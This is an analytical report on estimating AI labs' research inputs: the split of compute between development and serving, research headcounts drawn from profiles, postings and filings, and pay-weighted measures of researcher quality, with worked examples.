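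| Company and period | Development | Serving | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8bn | About $8bn | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The press reported Anthropic's $4.1 billion as a training cost, but Epoch AI interprets it as covering all development compute. If it covered only training in a narrow sense, it would exclude experiments. However, Anthropic's own accounts allow for at most about $1 billion of compute beyond the $4.1 billion.

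OpenAI's two rows matter most for attribution. Its total compute bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but development spending grew only about 1.6-fold because serving models took a larger share of the bill. If compute has a weight of 0.6, growth in the total bill would contribute 0.52 to the growth of research output, and growth in development spending would contribute 0.29. Both contributions ignore changes in price. The 1.6-fold estimate also depends on the guess about amortization. If development compute in 2024 was $4 billion, it doubled in 2025, and if it was $7 billion, it grew by less than a fifth.

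The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate final runs from experiments. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP allows a rough check on the share spent on final runs. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If Anthropic's margin on serving was 70%, it spent about $4.1 billion on compute other than serving in the first half of 2026, enough for 29 such runs. At 10% utilization, which is possible for reinforcement learning, the same run costs $560 million, and the money would pay for seven. Some of the models Anthropic released may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, but final runs probably remained a minority of its development compute too.

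### Why the share is not constant

The few cases available are evidence against estimating every lab's development compute from a single share, such as assuming that the final run accounts for 10% and multiplying its compute by ten.

Labs may devote different shares of their compute to final runs, partly because followers can learn from leaders. A lab at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail, whereas a lab behind it may learn which ones worked from papers, rumors or a rival's product. After OpenAI released o1, several other labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive because they have only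 three companies, with wide error bars on each. Both Chinese companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying had not removed the need for experiments.

Copying also lets a follower benefit from work that its own figures leave out. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, and Epoch AI estimates that they may have contained 100 billion tokens. If the Claude model had 100 billion active parameters, generating them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of V3's pretraining. Anthropic's records would presumably count this as serving compute. The exchanges were valuable because Anthropic had spent far more on developing Claude, and none of that spending appears in MiniMax's accounts. An attribution study of MiniMax would include the benefit in the residual.

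Reinforcement learning has changed the relation between the two kinds of compute at the frontier itself. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning methods then made small amounts of post-training far more productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with round numbers. Where a lab had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, it could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Finding out how to do so took many experiments. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its development spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. (The $9 billion is an earlier projection and roughly agrees with half of the later total.)

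Experiments are also harder to separate from the training that produces the released model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes four parallel runs of one post-training stage, each with a different learning rate (how far each training step changes the model). The four runs each used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, a total of 36,864 chip-hours. If the team kept only one version, three quarters of that compute was experimental. According to the report, the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team had to search for good settings for each new base model. This is partly why they reported elapsed time instead of a single dollar cost.

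DeepSeek's V4 is harder to classify. The company trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. Careful analysts could disagree about whether training the specialists was part of the final run. Counting it as experiments would raise DeepSeek's experimental compute and lower its final-run compute by the same amount.

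Labs also move chips between uses, sometimes within months. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. If its fleet grew by the same percentage every month that year, OpenAI had about 210,000 H100-equivalents in mid-July, and the run used between a fifth and half of them. When the run ended, those chips became available for experiments or customers.

Development's share of compute spending could change again in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI. If development kept its half, it would receive $25 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. If customer demand reduced development's share to 35%, it would receive $17.5 billion, about twice as much as in 2025. The two cases differ by 0.21 in the accounting equation, which is three quarters of the residual in the earlier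 worked example.

### When final runs stay flat and experiments triple

Suppose a lab spends 10 units of compute on final runs in each of two years, while its experimental compute grows from 90 units to 270. Compute for serving grows from 35 units to 280, so development (final runs plus experiments) falls from 74% of all compute to 50%, as it did at OpenAI. As in the first worked example, algorithmic efficiency triples, effective labor grows 1.5-fold, and the weights are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labor. Labor contributes 0.16 of the total log growth of 1.10. The rest of the calculation depends on which compute series the analyst uses.

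| Series used for compute | First year | Second year | Growth | Contribution of compute | Residual as share of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 10 | None | 0 | 85% |
| Experimental compute | 90 | 270 | 3 times | 0.66 | 25% |
| Development compute | 100 | 280 | 2.8 times | 0.62 | 29% |
| All compute | 135 | 560 | 4.1 times | 0.85 | 8% |

The second row is the correct one. An analyst who used final runs would find that 85% of progress had no measured cause, and might credit much of it to AI systems helping with research. Using the lab's whole fleet would leave only 8% unexplained and suggest that AI had hardly helped. Assuming that final runs are always 10% of development compute doesn't help, because final-run compute was flat and the resulting estimate would be flat too. In this example, the final runs' share fell from 10% to under 4%.

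Assuming the wrong share doesn't distort estimated growth rates if the true share stays constant. If an analyst assumes 10% and the true share is 20% in both years, the growth estimate is still correct. The estimate is wrong when the true share changes, and outsiders know least about those changes. OpenAI is the only lab for which there is even rough evidence of how the share has moved, because its final-run compute appears to have fallen between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

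Development compute closely approximates experimental compute because final runs are a small part of it. Even if their share rose from 10% to 25% in a year, the substitution would overstate compute's contribution by only 0.11. A reliable yearly split between development and serving is therefore more useful for attribution than a precise cost for every model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three measures for the public to track, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Calculating a growth rate requires at least two such snapshots with the same definitions.

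For OpenAI, the choice of series would change the sign of compute's estimated contribution. If GPT-5's final run took half as much compute as GPT-4.5's, a study based on flagship runs would put that contribution at −0.42. A study based on the rise in development spending from $5 billion to $9 billion would put it at +0.35, or higher if the price of computation fell over the year.

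## Counting research staff from profiles, job postings and filings

The labor term in the accounting equation requires the number of people doing research at each lab and how fast that number grows. Labs rarely publish these figures. Their filings and press statements usually give headcount for the whole company, so analysts look for more detail in employees' LinkedIn profiles and the labs' job postings.

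### From profiles to a headcount

Workforce-data firms such as Revelio Labs sell staff estimates for thousands of companies. A count based on profiles usually takes five steps:

1. Collect every profile that names the lab as an employer.
2. Merge duplicate profiles, and the different names the employer goes by.
3. Use the dates of each job to work out who worked there on a given day.
4. Classify job titles as research or something else.
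5. Scale up the result to allow for staff without profiles.

OpenAI's headcount can vary widely depending on which employer name an analyst looks up. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 staff in June 2026 and lists the employer as a financial services company. A separate Revelio Labs page, *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, gives 464 staff in December 2025. An analyst who used the wrong entry could be off by a factor of about 20.

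Counts based on profiles also include people who aren't on the staff, because anyone can name a lab as their employer. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* counts 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, and another 85 in North Africa and the Arab states. Many are probably contractors or people with inaccurate profiles.

Contractors make headcounts hard to compare across labs, even when their profiles are accurate. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 open roles at xAI for people who label or write training data. Other labs mostly buy this work from outside firms, so the same job adds to xAI's headcount but not to theirs. Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, but its sources don't all define staff in the same way.

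Dating the jobs is hardest at fast-growing companies, because new employees may take months to update their profiles. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If a company's staff grows 2.7-fold a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, and every new hire takes three months to update their profile, the profiles will miss 22% of the staff.

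Profile counts can also be too high, because some people leave a lab without updating their profiles, and someone who moves between labs can be counted at both. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a finding by the venture capital firm SignalFire that OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over the previous two years and Anthropic 80%. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, so out-of-date profiles would mostly inflate OpenAI's total.

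Even a correct payroll count can overstate research labor. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some departing researchers to noncompete agreements for six to twelve months, during which it pays their full salary but gives them no work.

Job titles often don't separate researchers from other technical staff. Several labs call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whether they design training methods or maintain the billing system. Revelio Labs divides Anthropic's staff into sales and marketing (36%), finance and operations (34%) and engineering (29%), with no category for research.

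The few public counts of technical specialists depend heavily on definitions. ETO, a technology data project at Georgetown University that uses Revelio's data, lists 171 "AI workers" at OpenAI, meaning people with a high probability of working with AI. It lists 672 in a broader category of people with technical skills and a "reasonable probability" of working with AI. Neither figure is a count of researchers, and both may omit recent hires. OpenAI's own statistics are just as hard to use because the company defines "researcher" broadly.

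The correction for missing profiles is least reliable for Chinese labs. LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023, so a count for DeepSeek or Alibaba would be based on a small and unusual group of employees.

### What the law and the platforms allow

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids scraping profiles. In 2022, a US appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping profiles anyone can view without logging in probably doesn't violate the main federal law against hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ, a workforce analytics company, had broken its contract with LinkedIn. A researcher who scrapes public profiles in the United States is therefore more likely to face a contract claim or a blocked account than a hacking charge.

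European data protection law covers personal information even when people have made it public themselves. A research team needs a legal basis for collecting profiles and should keep no more detail than it needs, though the law makes some allowances for research. Publishing only totals protects the people counted but doesn't remove these duties. Many teams instead license data from a workforce-data firm and accept corrections and classifications that they can't fully check.

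### How far the totals disagree

Public totals for OpenAI differ by thousands of people, and some contradict themselves.

| Source | Date | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Press report | Late 2023 | 770 |
| Revelio Labs | 2023 | 2,811 |
| Clay | April 28, 2025 | 4,516 |
| Clay | June 9, 2025 | 5,527 |
| Unify | April 2026 | 2,659 |
| Revelio Labs | June 2026 | 10,021 |

The press figure comes from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Clay's *OpenAI* (2025), a page from a sales-data company, reports that staff fell 35% in the month to April 28. Six weeks later, Clay's total was 22% higher. OpenAI didn't lose a third of its staff that spring, so the data or the method must have changed. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) contradicts itself, giving 2,659 employees worldwide and 5,012 in New York alone.

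One comparison found that press figures for OpenAI's total staff roughly matched market research firms' estimates until the end of 2023, but were about half as large after that. Nobody has fully explained the gap, though the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers. If the ratio still held in June 2026, a press figure equivalent to Revelio's total would be about 5,000 employees. OpenAI's staff could therefore be anywhere from about the size of Anthropic's to twice as large.

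Epoch AI avoids the commercial estimates and relies on company disclosures and press reports. Its dataset has 51 staff counts for 11 companies, and most include a note on whether they cover the whole company. Its figure of 52 OpenAI staff at the end of 2016 may be too high, because it comes from a tax form on which organizations report how many people they employed during the year, including anyone who had left by December.

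Press counts also appear irregularly. Epoch AI warns that a staff count in a news report may be months old. If a company's staff grows 2.7-fold a year, a six-month-old count is 39% too low.

Anthropic's stock market filing can be used to check a commercial headcount series. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The filing also gives revenue of $1.4 million per employee for the year to September 2025. Dividing that year's revenue by this ratio suggests roughly 1,760 to 2,170 employees, allowing for rounding and uncertainty about revenue in late 2024.

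The table compares these figures with Revelio's. The 2023 figure is another press count from Pasricha. The June 2026 figure is interpolated between the two dates in the filing, assuming that staff grew by a constant percentage each month.

| Date | Revelio Labs | Filing or press | Difference | Revelio ÷ other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 729 | 300 | 429 | 2.4 |
| End of 2024 | 1,341 | 940 | 401 | 1.4 |
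| September 2025 | 2,467 | 1,760 to 2,170 | 297 to 707 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| June 2026 | 4,747 | About 4,140 | About 600 | 1.1 |

Revelio's overcount of Anthropic's staff stayed at a few hundred people as the company grew, so it shrank as a percentage. The reason may be that a fairly steady number of people name Anthropic as their employer without being on its staff. New hires who update their profiles late can't explain the overcount, because they would make Revelio's totals too low.

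An error like this makes growth look slower than it was. From the end of 2024 to June 2026, Revelio's series grew 2.3-fold a year, while the filing implies 2.7-fold. Subtracting 400 people from every Revelio figure raises its growth rate to 2.8-fold. With a weight of 0.4 for labor, Anthropic's staff growth would contribute 0.34 a year to research output using Revelio's figures and 0.40 using the filing's. The difference is small, even though Revelio's first total was more than twice the press count.

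Revelio and press reports agree more closely on OpenAI's growth rate than on its total staff. Revelio's totals imply that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2023, and press counts available in 2025 implied about 1.7-fold. The same press counts implied about 3-fold a year for Anthropic. But all these figures cover whole companies, not just research staff. If Anthropic's research staff had grown 1.7-fold a year while the company grew 2.7-fold, using the company's growth rate would overstate labor's contribution by 0.18, about two thirds of the residual in the earlier worked example.

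### Why Google DeepMind's headcount is not comparable

OpenAI's total staff count includes people in sales, recruiting and office operations. At Google, many people in similar jobs work outside DeepMind. For large companies, Epoch AI uses the staff count of the main AI division where one exists, and notes that this count can also miss people elsewhere in the company who work on AI research or products.

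Total headcount could be a misleading guide to the number of researchers when a lab relies on its parent company for sales and other support. According to Denain and Hutcheson, sales and related roles made up 28% of OpenAI's open positions in March 2026, whereas DeepMind's postings revealed little about sales because Google's existing sales force handles Gemini. Suppose two labs each have 1,500 researchers. An independent lab with 3,500 other staff would have a headcount of 5,000, while a division that relies on its parent for most support might have only 2,500. The division would look half the size despite having as many researchers.

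Reorganizations add a separate error. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023, the division's headcount jumped without Google hiring anyone. A study that starts before the merger has to add the two labs' earlier staff together.

### Estimating researchers missing from two lists

Papers and technical reports can also help find researchers, but an author list alone is a poor staff count. It can include interns, outside collaborators and people in other fields. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, for example, has four authors but is about employment, not AI methods. An author list also misses researchers whose work the lab keeps secret. Combining author lists with profiles, however, makes it possible to estimate how many people both miss.

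Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the profiles are the first catch and the authors are the second. If P researchers have profiles, A appear as authors and B appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = P × A ÷ B

Suppose a lab has 600 researchers with profiles and 400 who have recently appeared as authors, with 240 on both lists. Profiles therefore cover 60% of the authors. If they cover the same share of all researchers, the estimated total is 600 × 400 ÷ 240 = 1,000. The two lists together name 760 different people, so an estimated 240 more are on neither. With lists of this size, chance alone would usually move the estimate by no more than about 60 in either direction.

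The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that researchers with a profile are just as likely to be authors as those without one. That is doubtful at an AI lab, where some researchers enjoy public attention and others work on confidential projects and say little about their jobs. Suppose half of the 1,000 researchers are publicly active, with an 80% chance of having a profile and a 60% chance of being an author. For the other half, the chances are 40% and 20%. The lists still contain 600 and 400 people, but now 280 are on both, and the estimate falls to 857.

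The table adds errors in matching names and in the lists themselves.

| Situation | Profiles | Authors | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, accurate lists | 600 | 400 | 240 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Publicly active researchers favor both lists | 600 | 400 | 280 | 857 | 1,000 |
| Analyst misses a tenth of the matches | 600 | 400 | 216 | 1,111 | 1,000 |
| 100 extra profiles belong to people not on the research staff | 700 | 400 | 240 | 1,167 | 1,000 |
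| Another 400 researchers can't appear on either list | 600 | 400 | 240 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

An analyst is likely to miss matches when people publish under one version of their name and use another on LinkedIn. Secrecy is the most serious problem, because the lists look the same whether or not the 400 hidden researchers exist. A third source, such as patents or contributions to public code, would help the analyst detect some dependence between the lists, but the hidden researchers would be missing from it too.

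Both lists must also describe staff on the same date, but papers often appear months after the work, when some authors have already left. A constant bias would not distort growth rates, but labs have been publishing less. If the researchers who stop publishing are mostly those without profiles, the overlap between the lists will rise and the estimate will understate growth.

### What job postings measure

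Job postings are easier to collect than profiles and describe the work in more detail. Denain and Hutcheson classified the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies. Its share had risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

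OpenAI had few research postings. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 roles in chip development and put them at 3% of the company's postings. That implies a total of 600 to 840 open roles, of which research would account for roughly 40 to 60. The research count also depends on how analysts classify jobs on the border between research and engineering, such as building the practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

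These shares are a poor measure of how much of the current staff does research. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and 700 other employees, and over a year it hires 60 more researchers and 700 more people for everything else. Research accounts for 8% of hiring, but researchers make up 20% of the staff at the end of the year. A low share of postings means that research is growing more slowly than the rest of the company, as long as turnover and the number of hires per posting are similar for both.

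That last condition often fails. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one "Research Engineer" posting might lead to ten hires or none. Revelio Labs counted 2,367 new Anthropic postings in 2025 and 2,532 in the first half of 2026, and estimated that Anthropic's staff grew by 1,793 and 1,613 over the same periods. This is a net gain of about 0.76 employees per posting in 2025 and 0.64 in the first half of 2026. An analyst who assumed the 2025 ratio would have overestimated net hiring in the first half of 2026 by about a fifth.

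A snapshot of job postings also gives too much weight to jobs that stay open for a long time. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, found 749 open roles at OpenAI in August 2026. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and another, for an alignment researcher, for two years. Such postings may be standing invitations to apply rather than single vacancies. If research postings stay open three times as long as sales postings, the ratio of research to sales postings will be three times as high in a snapshot as among new postings.

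Even the number of open roles is uncertain. Revelio Labs reports 1,649 active postings for OpenAI in 2026, more than twice FirstIn's figure. The two counts are from different dates, and one service may count duplicate advertisements or list a job separately for each city.

Epoch AI's daily archive, Frontier Lab Hiring, shows when each posting at OpenAI or Anthropic appears and disappears, so analysts can count new postings instead of relying on snapshots. It also preserves postings that the companies later delete. But a lab can remove a posting because it hired someone, changed its plans or rewrote the text, so even a complete archive measures intended rather than actual hiring.

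Job postings help fill the gap that LinkedIn leaves for Chinese labs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, one of them in sales. ByteDance and Alibaba may leave sales to other parts of the company, so their AI teams, like Google DeepMind, are hard to compare with other labs.

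The study's most useful finding for measuring labor is that technical postings asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience at the Chinese companies and 5.5 at the American ones. Part of the gap arises because Wu and colleagues counted campus recruitment, which made up nearly a fifth of open engineering roles at the Chinese companies, as requiring no experience. Among postings that stated a number of years, the Chinese average was 3.4, which cuts the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. The same number of researchers may therefore represent different amounts of effective labor in the two countries, although years of experience are only a rough guide to skill.

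The mix of junior and senior staff can also change within one lab. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found from the company's internal records that junior staff made up a shrinking share of its technical hires. According to a Wallstreetcn article on the study, junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14% in 2026, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%. If technical staff tripled over that period, as the whole company did in about a year, the number of junior employees doubled and the number of more senior ones grew 3.3-fold. If senior staff contribute more to research, headcount would understate the growth of effective labor.

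## Pay as a measure of researcher quality

A headcount gives a hundred senior researchers the same weight as a hundred new graduates, and outsiders can't observe how much each person contributes. Statistical agencies have this problem in every industry and use pay as a stand-in for skill. This is harder for AI labs because much of their employees' pay is in company shares, whose value depends on what investors expect.

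### The wage-weighted index

An hour of an experienced employee's time usually produces more than an hour of a newcomer's. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, therefore sorts workers into groups by age, education and sex, and estimates each group's skill from its hourly wage. For the private business sector, BLS (2012) added up the annual growth in each group's hours, weighted by the group's share of total pay:

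g_L = s_1 × ln(H_1′ ÷ H_1) + s_2 × ln(H_2′ ÷ H_2) + …

H_1 and H_1′ are the hours that group 1 worked in the first and second periods, and s_1 is its share of the wage bill, averaged over the two periods. BLS calls this a Törnqvist index.

Suppose a lab has 100 senior researchers who earn $1.5 million a year each and 100 new graduates who earn $0.5 million. A year later it has 120 seniors and 200 graduates, with the same pay and hours.

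| Group | First year | Second year | Log growth | Share of wage bill, first year | Second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 100 | 120 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| New graduates | 100 | 200 | 0.693 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 30.4% |

The log of effective labor grew by 0.696 × 0.182 + 0.304 × 0.693 = 0.34, a 1.4-fold increase, while headcount grew 1.6-fold. With a weight of 0.4, labor contributes 0.13 to the growth of research output, compared with 0.19 if labor is measured by headcount. The contribution is not very sensitive to the exact pay gap. It would be 0.17 if seniors earned 1.4 times as much as graduates, and 0.10 if they earned ten times as much.

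Weighting staff by pay probably makes little difference at Anthropic, even though the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. If technical staff tripled over the same period and seniors earned three times as much as juniors, effective labor grew 3.2-fold. The extra growth adds only 0.02 to labor's contribution, because juniors were a small share of staff throughout. But a split into two groups can't capture the effect of a handful of exceptional researchers, and age and education wouldn't identify them either.

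BLS doesn't apply the adjustment everywhere. Its official productivity figures for detailed industries still add up everyone's hours without weights.

### Does pay match contribution?

The index assumes that pay equals marginal contribution, the extra output an employer gets from one more hour of a person's work. The usual justification is competition, because an employer loses staff to rivals by paying less than that and loses money by paying more. For the index to work, pay only has to be proportional to contribution. If every researcher earned half of what they contributed, their shares of the wage bill would not change.

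Very high pay for AI researchers is not in itself evidence against the assumption. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so an idea that made all of it 1% more productive would have been worth $163 million. The same idea from an equally skilled researcher would have been worth $68 million in 2024, when OpenAI spent $6.8 billion. Pay that tracks contribution can therefore rise simply because the lab has more compute, and an analyst who attributes the increase to better staff will count some of the growth in compute twice.

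Bidding between labs is a more serious problem. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI人才天价薪酬背后*, an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that companies price a researcher by what they would lose if a rival hired that person. The premium then goes to whichever skill is scarcest, and it disappears when a different skill becomes scarce, even if the researcher is as good as before. The essay cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. If the new hires were paid more than the people who left, a measure based on pay would show an improvement in quality, whether the new hires were better or Meta had just paid more for similar people.

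Retention grants, which reward people for staying until a set date, also raise pay without changing anyone's work. They go to staff with tempting offers elsewhere, and those may not be the people who contribute most.

Non-compete terms can hold pay down. California doesn't enforce them, but British courts sometimes do. A researcher in London who would have to wait six to twelve months before joining a rival has less bargaining power than an equally good one in San Francisco.

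Some staff may also accept less money to work on a mission they believe in. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who are motivated by the work. If everyone at Anthropic accepted the same discount, it would not affect pay comparisons within the company, but it would make Anthropic's researchers look less skilled than they are in comparisons with other labs.

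Pay fails most clearly as a measure of researcher quality when shares gain value after a lab grants them. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, while employees' outstanding options let them buy at an average of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Companies normally set that price at the share's value on the day of the grant, so the shares behind a typical option had risen about 28-fold. Two people with the same skills and job could have very different wealth because one joined two years earlier. Fore cites a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more.

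### What the public sources cover

Nguyen's *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (2025) explains that employers who sponsor foreign staff for the H-1B visa must file the wage they will pay with the US Department of Labor. Several websites republish these filings, so the filings are the easiest source of pay by job title. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (2026) gives median salaries at OpenAI of $360,000 for research scientists and $255,000 for software engineers.

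The filings list only base salary. Shibu (2026) notes in *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* that the highest figure for a research scientist, $685,000, excludes stock and bonuses. The filings also cover only sponsored staff, who may differ from their colleagues in age and seniority.

Even base salary can be hard to read from H-1B filings. One OpenAI filing from 2025, reproduced by H1B Salary Data, gives a salary range of $400,000 to $600,000, but the site's headline salary is $400,000. The same record lists a "prevailing wage" of $179,837, the government's benchmark for similar jobs in the area. Confusing the prevailing wage with the salary offered might explain why America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* gives an average of only $167,033 for 2026, while Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) gives a median of $315,000 for Anthropic's "members of technical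 staff" in 2025.

Job postings usually include a pay range because California and New York require one. The ranges cover staff of any nationality, but they are often wide, leave out stock and don't show where in the range a new hire ends up. Self-reported pay sites such as Levels.fyi collect stock and bonuses, but their contributors are self-selected, and each has to decide how to value shares in a private company. An early Anthropic employee could enter the shares' value on the day of the grant or a figure many times higher.

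Company accounts give the most complete totals. Anthropic's staff cost more than $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion of stock pay, according to DoNews' *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended prospectus. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost at $106,920 per employee per month, based on the 5,300 staff at the end of September. Anthropic was growing fast and averaged about 4,700 staff over the quarter, which would make the monthly cost about $120,000 per employee.

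| Lab and period | Source | Pay per person per year | Stock included | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Visa filings | $360,000 (median) | No | 188 research scientist positions |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Visa filings | $315,000 (median) | No | 223 technical staff positions |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Accounts | $1.28 million (average, annual rate) | Yes | All staff |
| OpenAI's UK arm, 2025 | Accounts | £2.3 million (average) | Yes | All 110 staff |

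Anthropic's visa filings are reasonably consistent with its accounts. Excluding stock, its third-quarter staff costs come to about $450,000 a year per employee, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The filings are therefore a fair guide to cash pay, but they miss about two thirds of the total including stock, which is available only from accounts that don't separate researchers from salespeople.

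OpenAI's company-wide accounts are less helpful. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) reports research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, but gives no separate figure for pay. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 total, probably for compute. An even split between development and serving would imply a smaller amount, about $8 billion. The remaining $8.59 billion of the 2025 total covered pay and everything else, so labor was at most 45% of OpenAI's research spending that year.

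The share was lower at two Chinese labs. Epoch AI found from their prospectuses that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half. Those amounts were 25% and 28%, respectively, of each company's total spending on staff and development compute. The staff costs include stock pay and employees outside research, so a labor weight of 0.4 would be too high for either company.

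Press reports of individual offers are the weakest source. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮 writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that an Anthropic co-founder called such sums cheap for the value these researchers create. 宁明亮 also writes that a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

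The best-known offer, Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, could have reached $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and a very strong share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta months later on undisclosed terms and left in September 2026. Kabir, apparently describing the same case, says the researcher was recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. An analyst who entered that figure in a dataset would be recording an offer Tulloch refused.

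Such cases are also rare. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled list, has only 33 moves between five labs over 20 months.

### False growth from a rising share price

The Törnqvist index shows no growth when nobody's hours change, even if pay does. But it needs hours and pay for each group of staff, and labs publish neither. Growth in the total wage bill, which may be all an analyst has, is an unreliable measure of effective labor because the bill also grows when pay rises and hours stay the same.

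Suppose a lab employs the same 1,000 researchers for two years and gives each the same salary and number of shares each year. Investors triple their valuation of the company between the two years. For simplicity, the shares vest (become the employee's property) within the year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Salaries | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Stock pay | $0.7bn | $2.1bn |
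| Wage bill | $1.0bn | $2.4bn |

The wage bill grew 2.4-fold, so the analyst records growth in effective labor of ln 2.4 = 0.88, when the true figure is zero. Labor has a weight of 0.4, so the error adds 0.35 to its contribution. If research output and experimental compute both tripled, as in the first worked example, the true residual is 0.44, or 40% of output growth. The analyst instead finds a residual of 0.09, or 8%, and may conclude that AI systems contributed almost nothing.

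In practice the error would build up more slowly. US accounting rules value most stock awards on the day of the grant and spread that cost over the vesting period, often four years, so a later rise in the share price affects only new grants. With four-year vesting, the wage bill in the example would rise to $1.35 billion in the second year, giving a false contribution of 0.12, and would reach $2.4 billion only after four years of grants at the higher price.

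Some private companies issue shares that vest only once the company is sold or listed, and may then record several years of share-based pay expense in a single quarter.

OpenAI's UK subsidiary may be a real example. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that its staff costs rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025, including £168 million in share awards. If its staff grew 1.6-fold, Revelio's estimate for OpenAI as a whole, the cost per person rose 2.7-fold. The London office may have grown faster than that, and some of the increase could reflect more senior hires. But the median base salary in OpenAI's US visa filings was $310,000 in 2024, according to H1B Salary Data's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and H1B Salary Data lists the same figure for 2025.

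Growth in the wage bill can also understate growth in staff. Anthropic's staff costs were $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, averaging about $1.55 billion a quarter in the first half. The third quarter was only 10% above that average, although average headcount was probably about 45% higher. A large one-off charge early in the year could explain the difference.

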